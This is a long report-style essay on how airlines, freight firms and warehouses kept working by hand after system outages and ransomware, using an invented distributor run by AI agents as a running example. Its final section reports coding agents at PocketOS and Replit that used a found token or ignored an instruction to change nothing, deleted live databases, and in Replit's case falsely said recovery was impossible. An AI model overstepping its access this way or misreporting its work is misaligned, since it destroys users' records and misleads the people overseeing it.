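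Part of Delta's explanation is that it had more to repair. It said that 60% of its most important applications, including their backups, ran on Windows. The backups were therefore little help. Delta also said that its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If each took 15 minutes, that would be 10,000 hours of work, or about two days for 200 people working around the clock.

The other part concerns the program Delta used to track its crews. To assign a pilot or flight attendant to a flight, an airline must know where that person is, how long they have been on duty and what they are scheduled to do next. When the airlines stopped take-offs on the morning of 19 July, many Delta crews ended up in the wrong places. Every delay or cancellation then required more changes to the crew records.

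Delta's chief information officer, Rahul Samant, said the crew-tracking program was running again by about 11 a.m. on the first day but had been behind on a backlog of updates ever since. Two days after the outage began, the chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the program still could not effectively process the number of changes. A checklist of restored systems could have marked crew tracking as restored from the first morning, while the program's records of crew locations were hours or days out of date. Engineers use the term "stale state" for records that no longer match the world.

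The stale records then contributed to more changes. One or two crew members would reach the gate and wait for colleagues who were somewhere else. Before Delta could complete the crew, those who had arrived would reach their legal limit on working hours, and the airline would cancel the flight. The crew members and the aircraft were then in the wrong place for the next day's schedule, so a program that was already behind had more changes to process.

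The earlier calculation of catch-up time assumed that new work arrives at a steady rate. Delta's experience suggests adding a term for work that the backlog itself creates:

growth of backlog per hour = new orders + extra jobs caused by the backlog − capacity

In the earlier example, the distributor's restored system could work off 15 waiting orders an hour, so it cleared a backlog of 150 in 10 hours. Suppose each waiting order also causes one extra job every 10 hours, such as a customer complaint or a truck to rebook. The 150 waiting orders would then create 15 extra jobs an hour, using up all the spare capacity. Even with the system fully repaired, the backlog would stay at 150, and a larger one would grow.

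Even a perfect list of Delta's crew positions from just before its computers crashed would have helped for only a few hours, because crews kept moving, reaching their duty-hour limits and going to hotels. A takeover record should therefore show the age of each entry, because a truck's position is out of date within minutes, while the distributor's count of tinned tomatoes may still be right tomorrow.

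### The dispute over Delta's recovery

CrowdStrike accepts that its update caused the crashes, so the dispute is mainly about why Delta's disruption lasted so long. Delta blames its own heavy use of Windows, the incomplete data that the outage left behind, and CrowdStrike's failure to test the update properly. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of help. Fortune (2024) reports that Bastian said CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, while CrowdStrike said its chief executive had contacted Bastian personally and received no reply.

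American's quick recovery suggests that the update alone doesn't explain Delta's five days of cancellations. The airlines differed in their computers, crew software and much else, so the comparison doesn't show which of Delta's problems mattered most. The crew program was running again on the first morning, which suggests that the main problem was the backlog. But its data may have been late or incomplete because other servers were still down, in which case the number of machines affected also mattered.

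Both sides also have a lot of money at stake. Delta says the outage cost it more than $500 million, but their contract limits CrowdStrike's liability to twice the subscription cost unless there was gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Delta therefore benefits from attributing the whole disruption to the update, and CrowdStrike benefits from attributing most of it to Delta. The most useful evidence may be what Delta's executives said in the first few days, before the lawsuits, because they pointed to a weakness in Delta's own software even though they had reasons to defend the airline.

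Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike filed its own suit in federal court the same day. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Georgia judge allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* treats the same ruling as largely a defeat for Delta, because the judge dismissed several of its most serious claims and the contract may limit any damages. CrowdStrike's financial report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 describes the case as still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. A trial could reveal much more about the crew-tracking program.

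Passengers also sued CrowdStrike, but the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their case on 20 May. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that a separate passenger suit against Delta was still pending in June.

The US Department of Transportation began investigating Delta during the disruption. It closed the case in November 2025, and this became public the following June. Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that the department sought no penalties, on the grounds that passengers had received prompt refunds, adequate help with baggage and appropriate assistance for disabilities. This explanation covers customer service but not why the crew records fell behind.

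### Southwest's phone calls

Southwest had a similar failure 19 months earlier, without a global computer crash. A severe winter storm began to hit much of the United States on 21 December 2022, and many airlines cancelled flights. Most recovered as the weather improved, but Southwest's cancellations kept rising.

| Date in December 2022 | Southwest flights cancelled | Share of its schedule |
|---|---|---|
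| 25 | 1,854 | 43% |
| 26 | 3,037 | 71% |
| 27 | 2,731 | 64% |
| 28 | 2,525 | 61% |
| 29 | 2,397 | 58% |
| 30 | 34 | 1% |

The nearest thing to a comparison is Denver on 26 December, when the weather had warmed and other airlines had largely resumed normal service. Southwest still cancelled 415 flights there, about 75% of its schedule at the airport and about 90% of all cancellations in Denver that day. The storm can't easily explain such a large difference between airlines at one airport, but Southwest's network may explain some of it. Its aircraft and crews moved from city to city instead of returning to a few large hubs, so spare crews were harder to find.

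The two in-house programs that Southwest used to schedule its crews couldn't handle so many changes. Crews had to call the scheduling office to say where they were and ask what to do next. Some waited more than five hours, and a few went to sleep with the phone on hold and woke up still in the queue. Southwest assigned others to flights it had already cancelled, which could use up their legal working hours before they reached a flight that needed a crew.

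If each crew had five people and flew three flights a day, the 3,037 cancellations on 26 December would have left roughly 1,000 crews, or 5,000 people, to find. At 10 minutes per call, speaking to everyone once would take more than 800 hours. A hundred schedulers would need over eight hours, and by then much of what the first callers had told them would be out of date. Southwest eventually trained 1,000 additional employees to help crews by telephone.

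The phone calls did give Southwest current information that its software lacked, because crew members knew which city they were in. The distributor could likewise call its drivers, but this is practical only if the list of drivers' numbers is available and enough people can make the calls. If each caller writes the answer and the time in a shared list, the next scheduler doesn't have to ask again.

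On 26 December Southwest also began a "reset". It cancelled thousands of that week's flights in advance and stopped selling tickets for them. For three days it flew only about 40% of its schedule, and on 30 December it cancelled just 1% of its flights. Having fewer flights to staff gave the airline time to find its crews and move them where it needed them. The better weather must have helped too, and nobody can tell from one case whether an earlier or smaller cut would have been enough.

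The distributor could do the same. With 150 orders waiting, each causing one extra job every 10 hours, its backlog was not shrinking. If it accepted only 20 new orders an hour instead of 40, the backlog would begin to fall by 20 an hour. It would then fall faster as fewer waiting orders caused extra jobs, and would clear in under six hours. The firm's rule about which customers go without should also specify who may turn orders away, because a manager who has to settle that during the failure will probably wait too long.

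The pilots' union had warned about the scheduling system months before the storm. Its members picketed in the summer of 2022, complaining that the system often cancelled a delayed flight instead of finding a replacement crew, and that the airline then lost track of the people it had stranded. In November the union said Southwest was "one IT router failure away from a complete meltdown". A union has its own reasons for criticising management, but these warnings are more convincing than an explanation produced after the failure would be. Southwest's chief executive also acknowledged in November that the company had outgrown its tools.

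The transportation secretary held Southwest responsible, telling the airline in a letter of 29 December that weather had not caused the cancellations. A year later the department imposed a $140 million penalty over Southwest's treatment of passengers, ch-aviation reports. The department counted 16,900 cancelled flights over 11 days and more than two million stranded people. Southwest settled without accepting the findings, and it disputed many of them and pointed to the storm, according to Fortune (2023). As with Delta, the case was about consumer protection, so the penalty is weak evidence about what went wrong in the scheduling software.

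### Entering UK flight plans by hand

The clearest figures on manual capacity come from NATS, which runs most of the UK's air traffic control. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, its automatic system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan involved two places with the same three-letter code, in a combination of circumstances that had not occurred in more than 15 million earlier plans. The system and its backup both shut down within 20 seconds.

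A backup of this kind protects against a broken machine, but not against an input that both copies handle badly. The same would apply to a distributor whose backup ordering agent ran on the same model with the same instructions. If a strange order stopped the first agent, the firm would do better to give that order to a person before switching on the second.

NATS staff then had to process flight plans manually. The Civil Aviation Authority appointed an independent panel to investigate, whose final report is *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The panel found that the rate fell from as many as 800 plans an hour to 60, according to Newswav's account of the inquiry. Manual capacity was therefore 7.5% of the peak automated rate. The distributor's agents handle 40 orders an hour, so at the same ratio its staff would manage three, not the 15 assumed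 so far.

Aviation News describes official findings that give some of the reasons. The control centre had seven terminals for manual entry, and its staff had "not been trained" to enter full flight plans. With all seven in use, each terminal handled about one plan every seven minutes. At that speed, NATS would have needed more than 90 terminals to keep up with 800 plans an hour. Even if training had doubled the staff's speed, they would have handled only 15% of the busy-hour traffic.

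This weakens the idea that a good written procedure is enough for a manual takeover. It also suggests that firms should measure their manual capacity before they need it, using the staff and equipment they would have during a failure. The 7.5% is a poor guide for other firms, because flight plans are technical documents, while many restaurant orders are short. C.H. Robinson's staff, for instance, could answer well over half of their quote requests.

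Repair was also slow to begin. The system needed a full restart that engineers could not do remotely, and none was on site because of the holiday. An engineer took an hour and a half to arrive. At 800 flight plans an hour, 1,200 would come in during that time and staff would enter 90, leaving a backlog of 1,110 before the restart began. NATS could not let all those flights take off, so it restricted traffic, and the failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers.

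The panel's 34 recommendations included involving suppliers much sooner and reviewing the technical documentation so that engineers could recover the system faster, according to Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process*. The panel also wanted NATS to warn airlines and airports earlier about possible disruption (The Independent, 2024). An early warning gives customers time to make other arrangements, though it doesn't raise manual capacity. A school told at 6 p.m. that its delivery may not come can still change the next day's menu, which is much harder after the truck has failed to arrive.

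## Case reports: freight firms and warehouses that went back to paper

An airline that loses track of its crews can cancel flights, but a freight firm already has goods on the road and customers running low on stock, so its staff usually try to keep some of the work going with paper, telephones and fax machines, sometimes for weeks. Most of the well-documented cases began with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. The firms lost the programs that ran the work and, at least for a while, the records those programs kept.

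As in the airline cases, the software that stopped was conventional. Most of the figures come from the firms, which were trying to reassure investors and customers at the time.

### Maersk and TNT Express

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through companies around the world. It looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data. One victim was Maersk, a Danish company that then handled about one in seven of the world's shipping containers. The malware entered through accounting software at Maersk's Odessa office, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*. Deloitte, whose consultants helped with the recovery, says the attack disabled all of Maersk's Windows computers and stopped most of its operations.

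For the first three days after the attack, Maersk took orders by hand. Fortune (2017) reported that Vincent Clerc, a Maersk executive, said the company had lost no data but was having trouble processing orders from just before the breakdown. Customers believed they had booked, but Maersk's staff could not access the details of these open commitments. A few days later, Fortune (2017) reported that exporters and importers did not know where their cargo was and that ports could not accept new arrivals. Online booking returned on the Friday after the attack, although many of the company's 1,500 applications took longer.

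Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave the best-known figure for how much volume the company kept. He said at Davos in January 2018 that volume had fallen by only 20% during the ten days it took to rebuild the computers, and that people had handled the other 80% manually. The 80% is a round number, and people can't have handled all of it by hand, since online booking was back after three days. Maersk's annual report put the loss at $250 million to $300 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*.

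Maersk's recovery also depended on luck. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the company had about 150 domain controllers, servers that record who may use which parts of a network. Maersk kept no separate backup because these servers all copied one another, and NotPetya wiped every server it could reach. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack, and the company rebuilt its network from that copy. If the distributor keeps copies of its stock list on five connected computers, it is no better protected than Maersk was, and a printout would be safer.

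NotPetya also hit TNT Express, a European parcel company that FedEx had bought the year before. FedEx said that in the first week, TNT's trucks and planes ran normally between European depots, customers could use FedEx's own network instead, and anyone who wanted information had to telephone. In July, FedEx reported that all TNT's depots were open, but staff were still doing a significant part of the work by hand, and service and invoices were running late. It warned that TNT might never fully restore all the affected systems or recover all the important business data that the virus had encrypted.

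According to FedEx, TNT had restored nearly all its critical operational systems by September, but its volume, revenue and profit were still below their earlier levels. These statements don't give the percentage of volume TNT kept, but they suggest that it needed the lost records less for moving parcels than for billing. A nightly truck between depots can leave on time without a list of its contents, but nobody can prepare an invoice without knowing the sender, the weight and the price.

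### Nagoya's printed instructions

The most detailed account of manual work at a port is *名古屋港のコンテナターミナルにおけるシステム障害を踏まえ緊急に実施すべき対応策について*, a report by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). At about 6:30 a.m. on 4 July 2023, the system that runs Nagoya's five container terminals stopped, and an hour later its printer began printing a ransom note.

Dock workers kept loading and unloading ships from printed work instructions. The failure delayed 37 ships, by up to about 24 hours, but no ship is known to have skipped the port. Trucks could not deliver or collect containers for two and a half to three days, which affected an estimated 20,000 containers. The report doesn't explain why paper worked for ships and not for trucks. One likely reason is that a ship's loading plan is a fixed list drawn up beforehand, while each truck driver arrives at an unpredictable time and needs one particular container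 out of thousands.

The printed instructions were not enough by themselves. MLIT also credits workers who remembered how to do the job before the port had a computer system, and passes on a warning that planning to do everything by hand would be unrealistic. Several organisations hit by ransomware told IPA, a Japanese government agency, much the same. Its *ランサムウェア 被害から学ぶ教訓集* (2026) reports that manual work was possible because some employees had done it before computers took over, and that people worried about losing this knowledge as more of the work became digital. A firm whose AI agents have handled orders for ten years may have nobody left who remembers how to process them by hand.

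Some of the organisations IPA interviewed had written manual procedures for earthquakes and other natural disasters, and these also worked during ransomware attacks. Nagoya had a continuity plan for disasters but none for a system failure. The interviews are anonymous and IPA chose which lessons to publish, so readers can't tell from them how often such procedures fail.

Restoring the port's system took almost 60 hours. Technicians restored 45 virtual servers from backups in about ten hours, then found 132 malicious or suspect items in them, which took until the next morning to remove. Two of the main programs then could not exchange data for another seven hours. At 2:15 p.m. on 6 July, staff began comparing the restored data with the containers physically in the yard. The first terminal reopened 45 minutes later and the last at 6:15 p.m.

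Four hours is quick for reconciling a large port's records. The closed gates may have helped, because no trucks moved containers while they were shut and staff had printed records of the work on ships. If so, a firm that stops some movements during a failure loses business but has less to correct afterwards. The distributor might, for example, stop moving pallets between shelves until its stock records work again, while still shipping goods to customers.

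### A grocery wholesaler

United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler, does roughly the same work as the invented distributor, but on a much larger scale. It buys from 11,000 suppliers and delivers to 30,000 locations. On 6 June 2025 it took its systems offline after finding an intruder. A week later it was shipping and receiving at the great majority of its distribution centres, still partly by manual workarounds, according to UNFI (2025). Electronic ordering returned after 10 days and the other core systems after about 20.

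In its *Special Call* (2025), a conference with financial analysts, UNFI estimated that it had lost $350 million to $400 million in sales. It expected annual sales of about $31.7 billion, or $87 million a day, so the loss equaled four to five days of sales. If all of it fell within the 20 days before the core systems returned, UNFI kept 77% to 80% of its normal sales in that time. If it all fell in the first ten days, before electronic ordering came back, UNFI kept only 54% to 60% in those days. UNFI has not published daily figures, and the first few days were probably much worse than either average.

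UNFI estimated that the manual work also added about $20 million in costs over 20 days, including overtime, spoiled food and less efficient work in warehouses where staff could use only some of the usual systems. The distributor would have a similar problem if its staff worked until midnight picking orders that the agents' software normally sorts into an efficient route.

UNFI moved the food first and dealt with much of the paperwork later. On 16 July, almost three weeks after the core systems returned, UNFI said it was still working with customers and suppliers to catch up on purchase orders, invoices and payments. This order makes sense when food is spoiling, but it depends on someone recording who received what. If a driver leaves 30 cases at a school without a signed note, the distributor may later be unable to show that the school owes it money.

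UNFI's chief executive gave much of the credit to customers and suppliers, who worked with the company on temporary solutions. A chief executive would probably thank customers anyway, but they could help with the recovery. A shop that has run out of milk can say so by telephone, so the distributor could recover many lost orders if it still had its customers' numbers.

### Nine weeks of manual orders at Asahi

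Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, worked by hand for much longer. Attackers encrypted files on several servers and some personal computers on the morning of 29 September 2025. Four hours after the first signs of trouble, the company disconnected its network and isolated its data centre, which cut staff off from all their business systems, including ones the attackers had not damaged. These details come from Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026).

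Asahi therefore had to show that each system was clean before staff could use it again. A firm that stops trusting its AI agents could be in the same position. If the distributor's ordering, stock and booking agents all share one account, the distributor can't shut off the one making mistakes without losing the other two. Several organisations that IPA interviewed hesitated over what to switch off because they didn't know which systems depended on which.

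Asahi's staff took orders in person, by phone and by fax, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In the first week, they couldn't receive email from outside the company, according to The Star's *Asahi ships orders manually after cyberattack* (2025). Electronic ordering returned on 2 December for food and a day later for beer and soft drinks. Delivery times were back to normal by February, but the brewery didn't plan to ship its full range again until 7 April, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Asahi Breweries to Fully Resume Shipments in April* (2026).

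Accounts of how much Asahi managed to ship differ widely. Insurance Journal reported that a spokesperson in November put shipments at 10% of normal. *Asahi beer sales recover partially after cyberattack halted shipments* (Mathieu, 2025) reports that the brewery's October sales were over 90% of the previous year's. Both figures can't be true of the same thing, so the spokesperson may have meant the number of different products, or only some kinds of shipment. The sales figures are more credible because Asahi published them for investors and its later results were broadly consistent with them. As a percentage of the year before, revenue from October to December was in the low 80s for beer, about 70% for soft drinks and about 90% for food. December's sales include four weeks with electronic ordering.

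Soft drinks did worst at first, with sales at around 60% of the previous October's (Best, 2025, *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack*). They recovered to the mid-70s in November, while staff were still working by hand. Other sales fell further that month, which Asahi attributed partly to customers placing unusually large orders when shipments resumed in October, according to Just Food. October's figures may therefore overstate what Asahi could sustain by hand. Customers who fear shortages order early, which gives staff more work when they can do least. The distributor could limit this by capping each customer at its usual weekly order.

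Asahi seems to have coped mainly by selling fewer kinds of product. It resumed shipments of core brands, including its best-known beer, on 2 October, three days after the attack, and added others gradually. In December it was still handling only 107 different items. A short list makes manual work much easier, because an order form can fit on one page and workers can keep the few products near the loading doors. Southwest did something similar in 2022 when it cut the number of flights, although Asahi mainly cut the variety of goods.

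### Goods that people can't find or reach

Ransomware struck Askul, a Japanese company that sells office and household supplies, on 19 October 2025. The next day, Askul announced in *ランサムウェア感染によるシステム障害発生について* (2025) that it had stopped taking and shipping all orders. It then accepted fax orders for a few products. Trial shipments from late October covered 37 items, including copy paper and toilet paper, and Askul planned to extend them to 237 in mid-November, according to Jiji Press' *Askul to Resume Online Sales in Dec. at Earliest* (2025).

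ITmedia's *システムが止まった その1週間、情シスは何をしていたのか？* reports that Askul's sales to businesses in November were 95% lower than a year earlier. Askul also ran warehouses for other companies, so the failure delayed orders from retailers such as Muji.

Asahi kept most of its sales and Askul about 5%, although both used fax. Askul's warehouses are a more likely explanation for the difference than the way customers placed orders. In *バリューチェーン全体でアスクルが進めるEC物流のDX*, the Askul executive 宮澤 told the Japanese government that the company stores many kinds of goods and packs them together in many combinations, for delivery the same day or the next. The attackers encrypted several systems that run these warehouses, along with the backup files in the same data centre, according to Trend Micro's *アスクル株式会社のランサムウェア攻撃被害報告書を読み解く* (2025), which quotes Askul's investigation. Askul's president blamed the stoppage on disruption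 to its "highly automated logistics systems", according to Security Affairs' *Askul data breach exposed over 700,000 records after ransomware attack*.

Two things can go wrong in such a warehouse. The first is that workers may not be able to find the goods. In a traditional warehouse, every product has its own shelf, and an experienced picker knows where it is. In many modern warehouses, software assigns each delivery to whatever space is free. This saves room and works well as long as the software can tell workers where to go. But shampoo may be beside printer ink in one aisle and dog food in another, and pickers have no reason to remember either location.

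Suppose the distributor ran a warehouse like this with 10,000 storage places, and a worker could check one every five seconds. To find a product stored in only one place, she would have to check half of them on average, which would take about seven hours. A better approach would be to count everything once. At 30 seconds per place, 20 workers could list the contents of the whole warehouse in a little over four hours, and anyone could then use the list to find a product. A printed list from the night before would save most of this work. Once people start picking by hand, they have to cross off what they take.

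The other problem is reaching the goods. In some automated warehouses, cranes or robots store goods on high racks or in tightly packed stacks of bins, with no room for a person to walk. A list may show that the printer ink is in the fifth bin down, but staff still need a way to get it out. The takeover record for such a warehouse needs instructions for running the machines locally, without the central computer. The firm could also keep its most urgent goods on ordinary shelves.

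Askul's public statements don't show how much each of these two problems contributed, but the order in which its operations resumed suggests that the warehouse was the bottleneck. Businesses could order a limited range online again after about six weeks, according to The Record's *Japan’s Askul resumes limited online sales 6 weeks after ransomware attack*. Jiji Press' *Askul Resumes System-Based Shipments after Cyberattack* (2025) reports that Askul didn't resume shipping with its logistics system until two weeks later, on 17 December, starting with two centres, with eight more to follow.

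Askul's accounts also suggest that plenty of goods sat in its warehouses. A special loss of 5.2 billion yen included the reduced value of products that had passed their shipping date, according to Japan IR's *ASKUL Corporation* (2026). Some of those products may have stayed in the warehouses because nobody could order them. Manufacturers also told IPA that when the production system stopped, they had stock in the building but could not deliver it.

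### Warehouse attacks in 2026

Similar attacks have continued this year. On 13 July the Japanese food company Nichirei shut down its group's systems after an intrusion. The shutdown disrupted deliveries to and from its cold stores and shipments of its own frozen food. Nichirei planned to restart in stages from 17 July, according to ITmedia. A cold store can't wait for its systems to come back, because arriving frozen food has to go straight into a freezer even if nobody can record where.

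In August, a cyberattack disrupted eight European warehouses belonging to CEVA Logistics, which runs more than 1,000 worldwide. CFi.CN's *Ceva欧洲8仓库遭网络攻击 大批零售商发货严重延迟* (2026) reports that CEVA's air, sea, road and rail business continued as usual, but the attack still affected retailers that relied on those eight warehouses. The Dutch online shop bol took some products off its site and warned that it might cancel or delay orders. It also stopped exchanging data with CEVA, so even if CEVA had repaired its warehouse systems, they would have received no new orders from bol until bol felt safe reconnecting.

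The distributor's customers and hauliers might react the same way to an agent that had sent false orders, and could block its messages, and perhaps the firm's whole account, for weeks. Staff would then need named contacts at each company who recognised their voices or could call them back on a known number.

Some CEVA services were running again within days, but on 12 August the company was still dealing with the attack (Henry-Fellows, 2026, *CEVA Logistics continues grappling with cyber attack*). In November, ransomware hit Santos, Brazil's largest port, which was still restoring its systems a week later (Greig, 2026, *Shipping giant Maersk says recent cyber incident affected legacy system*). Neither has yet provided the kind of detail that exists for Nagoya.

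### Putting the paper back into the computer

When the systems return, staff have to enter what happened during the outage. They may also have to re-enter work from before the failure, because the newest backup may not be safe. Attackers were inside Asahi's network for about ten days before they struck. According to Trend Micro, Askul's attackers were inside its network for more than four months. A backup made during such an intrusion may contain the attackers' software. An older one is safer but lacks everything recorded since.

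Some of the organisations that IPA interviewed restored old backups and then had to correct large amounts of data by hand, which exhausted staff who had already been working without computers. One said its IT department and the rest of the business saw the recovery differently. The technicians had a working system again, but other staff had to use it with incorrect records of recent orders.

For example, suppose the distributor works on paper for ten working days after the failure, then restores a backup made ten working days before it. The backup lacks the 3,200 orders that the agents handled, at 320 a day, and the 1,200 that staff handled on paper, at 120 a day. The staff would need copies of all 4,400 orders to enter them. If they can enter 30 an hour, twice as fast as they can handle new ones, they would need about 147 hours, or more than 18 working days.

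AI agents restarted on this database could ship some orders twice. Orders that were waiting when the firm made the backup would still appear to be waiting, even though customers received the goods weeks ago. Staff should therefore mark those orders as finished before allowing the agents to ship anything. The paper delivery notes would be the best evidence of which ones to mark.

Nagoya had kept backups for only the last three days, and these contained malware. To reduce the problem, MLIT advises ports to keep older copies of programs, which change rarely, and to copy changing data such as container records as often as possible. A firm could then restore its programs from a clean copy several weeks old and add the latest orders and stock from a separate file. This is another reason to keep the event log outside the system it describes. The distributor would still have to check the log for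 false entries that an attacker or a faulty agent could have added.

Little is known about how accurately firms entered their paper records. Nagoya compared its data with real containers, and UNFI described a backlog of invoices and payments, but neither gave an error rate. Asahi's report covers the attack and the restoration of its computers in some detail but does not describe what happened to nine weeks of paper orders.

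### Which records made the difference

The UNFI range below is a calculation from its estimated lost sales, and Asahi's figures compare revenue with the same months a year earlier.

| Case | Time without normal systems | Manual method | Share of normal volume | Missing information | Catching up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | 3 days for online booking, about 10 to rebuild | Orders through other channels | About 80%, according to its chairman | Location of cargo, orders placed just before the attack | No details |
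| TNT Express, 2017 | Over 3 weeks, longer for some systems | Manual processing, telephone, FedEx's network | No figure | Data for invoices, some of it perhaps lost for good | Late invoices |
| Nagoya, 2023 | About 60 hours | Printed instructions for ships | Ships served up to a day late, no trucks | Current container records | Compared data with containers before reopening |
| UNFI, 2025 | 10 days for electronic ordering, about 20 for core systems | Workarounds and overtime | Roughly 54% to 80% of sales, depending on when the losses fell | Electronic orders, purchase orders and invoices | Several weeks for invoices and payments |
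| Asahi, 2025 | 9 weeks | Telephone, fax and visits | Beer low 80s, soft drinks about 70%, food about 90%, October to December | All business systems, and at first outside email | No details |
| Askul, 2025 | 6 weeks for online orders, over 8 for the warehouse system | Fax, for few products | About 5% of business sales in November | Warehouse data and its backups | No details |

Good backups did not guarantee a quick recovery. Asahi had clean backups but still worked by hand for nine weeks, about as long as Askul, which lost some of its backups. The firms differed more in how much they could ship in the meantime, which seems to have depended on whether people could reach the goods. But the two businesses also differ in many other ways. A brewery sends large quantities of a few products to regular buyers, which would be easier to do by hand in any warehouse.

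The cases also suggest that a firm most needs to copy the information it cannot get back from others. Customers can repeat an order over the telephone, and hauliers know which trucks they have promised, but nobody outside the firm can tell a picker which shelf the cheddar is on or which of two customers an agent reserved it for. A takeover record that has to be short should start with facts like these. A full copy of every order seems partly less necessary, since UNFI and Asahi evidently got many orders from customers again. The case for printing stock locations and reservations is stronger, although only Nagoya gives direct evidence that a printout kept work moving.

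Even the official report on Nagoya relies on what the port operators' association told the ministry. Everything known about the manual work at Maersk, TNT, UNFI, Asahi and Askul comes from the companies, their advisers or reporters who spoke to them. The companies' revenue figures are fairly reliable because misleading investors is illegal, but their explanations are weaker evidence. A company that has just disappointed its customers has good reason to praise its staff's improvisation and say little about lost orders.

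## Case reports: AI agents that deleted or distorted operating records

The airlines and freight firms lost their records because ordinary software failed or criminals encrypted it. An AI agent can do similar damage using access that the firm gave it, and can also leave records that look normal but are wrong. Most well-documented cases come from software companies. One of these ran bookings for car rental firms, which is close to logistics because a rental firm has to know which vehicle it has promised to whom.

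### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing, when a login credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a way to authorise the deletion and found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data.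 The volume turned out to hold the live database, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds with a single command, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation.

The volume also held its own backups, so these disappeared too. The newest other backup that Crane could use was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Three months of reservations were missing, along with the accounts of new customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and email confirmations. By that evening, the firms were operating on the three-month-old backup, with large gaps.

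These sources survived because other companies held them and the agent's token gave no access to them. Each probably contained only part of a booking. A payment shows who paid and how much, but it may not show which car they reserved. Some newer rental firms were missing from the restored database but still in Stripe, which kept billing them, and Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. The distributor could make its own records easier to match by putting its order number on every confirmation email, haulier request and invoice. Without a shared number, staff have to match records by name and amount, and the orders of a restaurant that buys the same goods every Tuesday would be hard to tell apart.

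The agent also wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. Even if this explanation was accurate, it didn't help a rental clerk who needed the name of the customer at the counter.

### How long the outage lasted

Sources give different dates for the deletion, but Friday 24 April is the best supported, because Crane was there and wrote first. Crane, writing on a Saturday, puts the deletion on the previous afternoon, one day after an announcement that Railway made on 23 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would also make it Saturday.

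The common figure of a 30-hour outage is also doubtful. The data had been missing for roughly 30 hours when Crane published his post, and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover them. On Sunday he announced that the data were back. Leib reports that Railway restored them within 30 minutes after its chief executive spoke with Crane.

The repair therefore took half an hour but came more than 30 hours after the deletion. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, but the agent's command made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane had contacted two Railway executives on social media within ten minutes. His post quotes a reply from the chief executive, although Crane later said the chief executive had acted "the moment he found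 out". It isn't clear why the repair started so late. In any case, the distributor should know what copies its hosting company keeps and have a phone number for someone who can restore them.

The restored database presumably had no records from after Friday afternoon, but the rental firms had spent the weekend rebuilding old bookings and taking new ones. Somebody then had to merge the two sets of records to avoid losing the weekend's bookings too. Railway doesn't mention this step in its account.

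Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower ones, but that the process for creating a token made the broadest the easiest to choose. In either case, PocketOS didn't know what its agent could reach. An agent can use any password it finds, so the distributor can't rely on a list of the permissions it meant to grant. It could test the agent's actual access by logging in as the agent and trying to delete a dummy backup.

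Railway now delays deletions requested by software for 48 hours, as it already did for those made on its website. This delay would have saved PocketOS's data, because the founder noticed the deletion at once, but it might not protect a firm that closes at weekends. If an agent deleted the distributor's stock records at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion would become final at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone came back to work. The delay should be longer than the longest period a firm is closed.

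### What Replit's agent said about recovery

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to change nothing, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the database belonged to a demonstration app, although the data were real, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

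When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent falsely replied that a restore was impossible because it had destroyed every earlier version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the restore function worked when Lemkin used it. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

At both PocketOS and Replit, a usable backup existed while the person in charge had been led to think there was none. If the distributor made the same mistake after losing three months of orders, about 20,000 in all, staff re-entering 30 an hour would need 667 hours to replace records that a technician might restore in a few hours. The runbook should list every backup, where it is, who can restore it, and when someone last did so successfully, so that nobody has to ask the agent that caused the damage.

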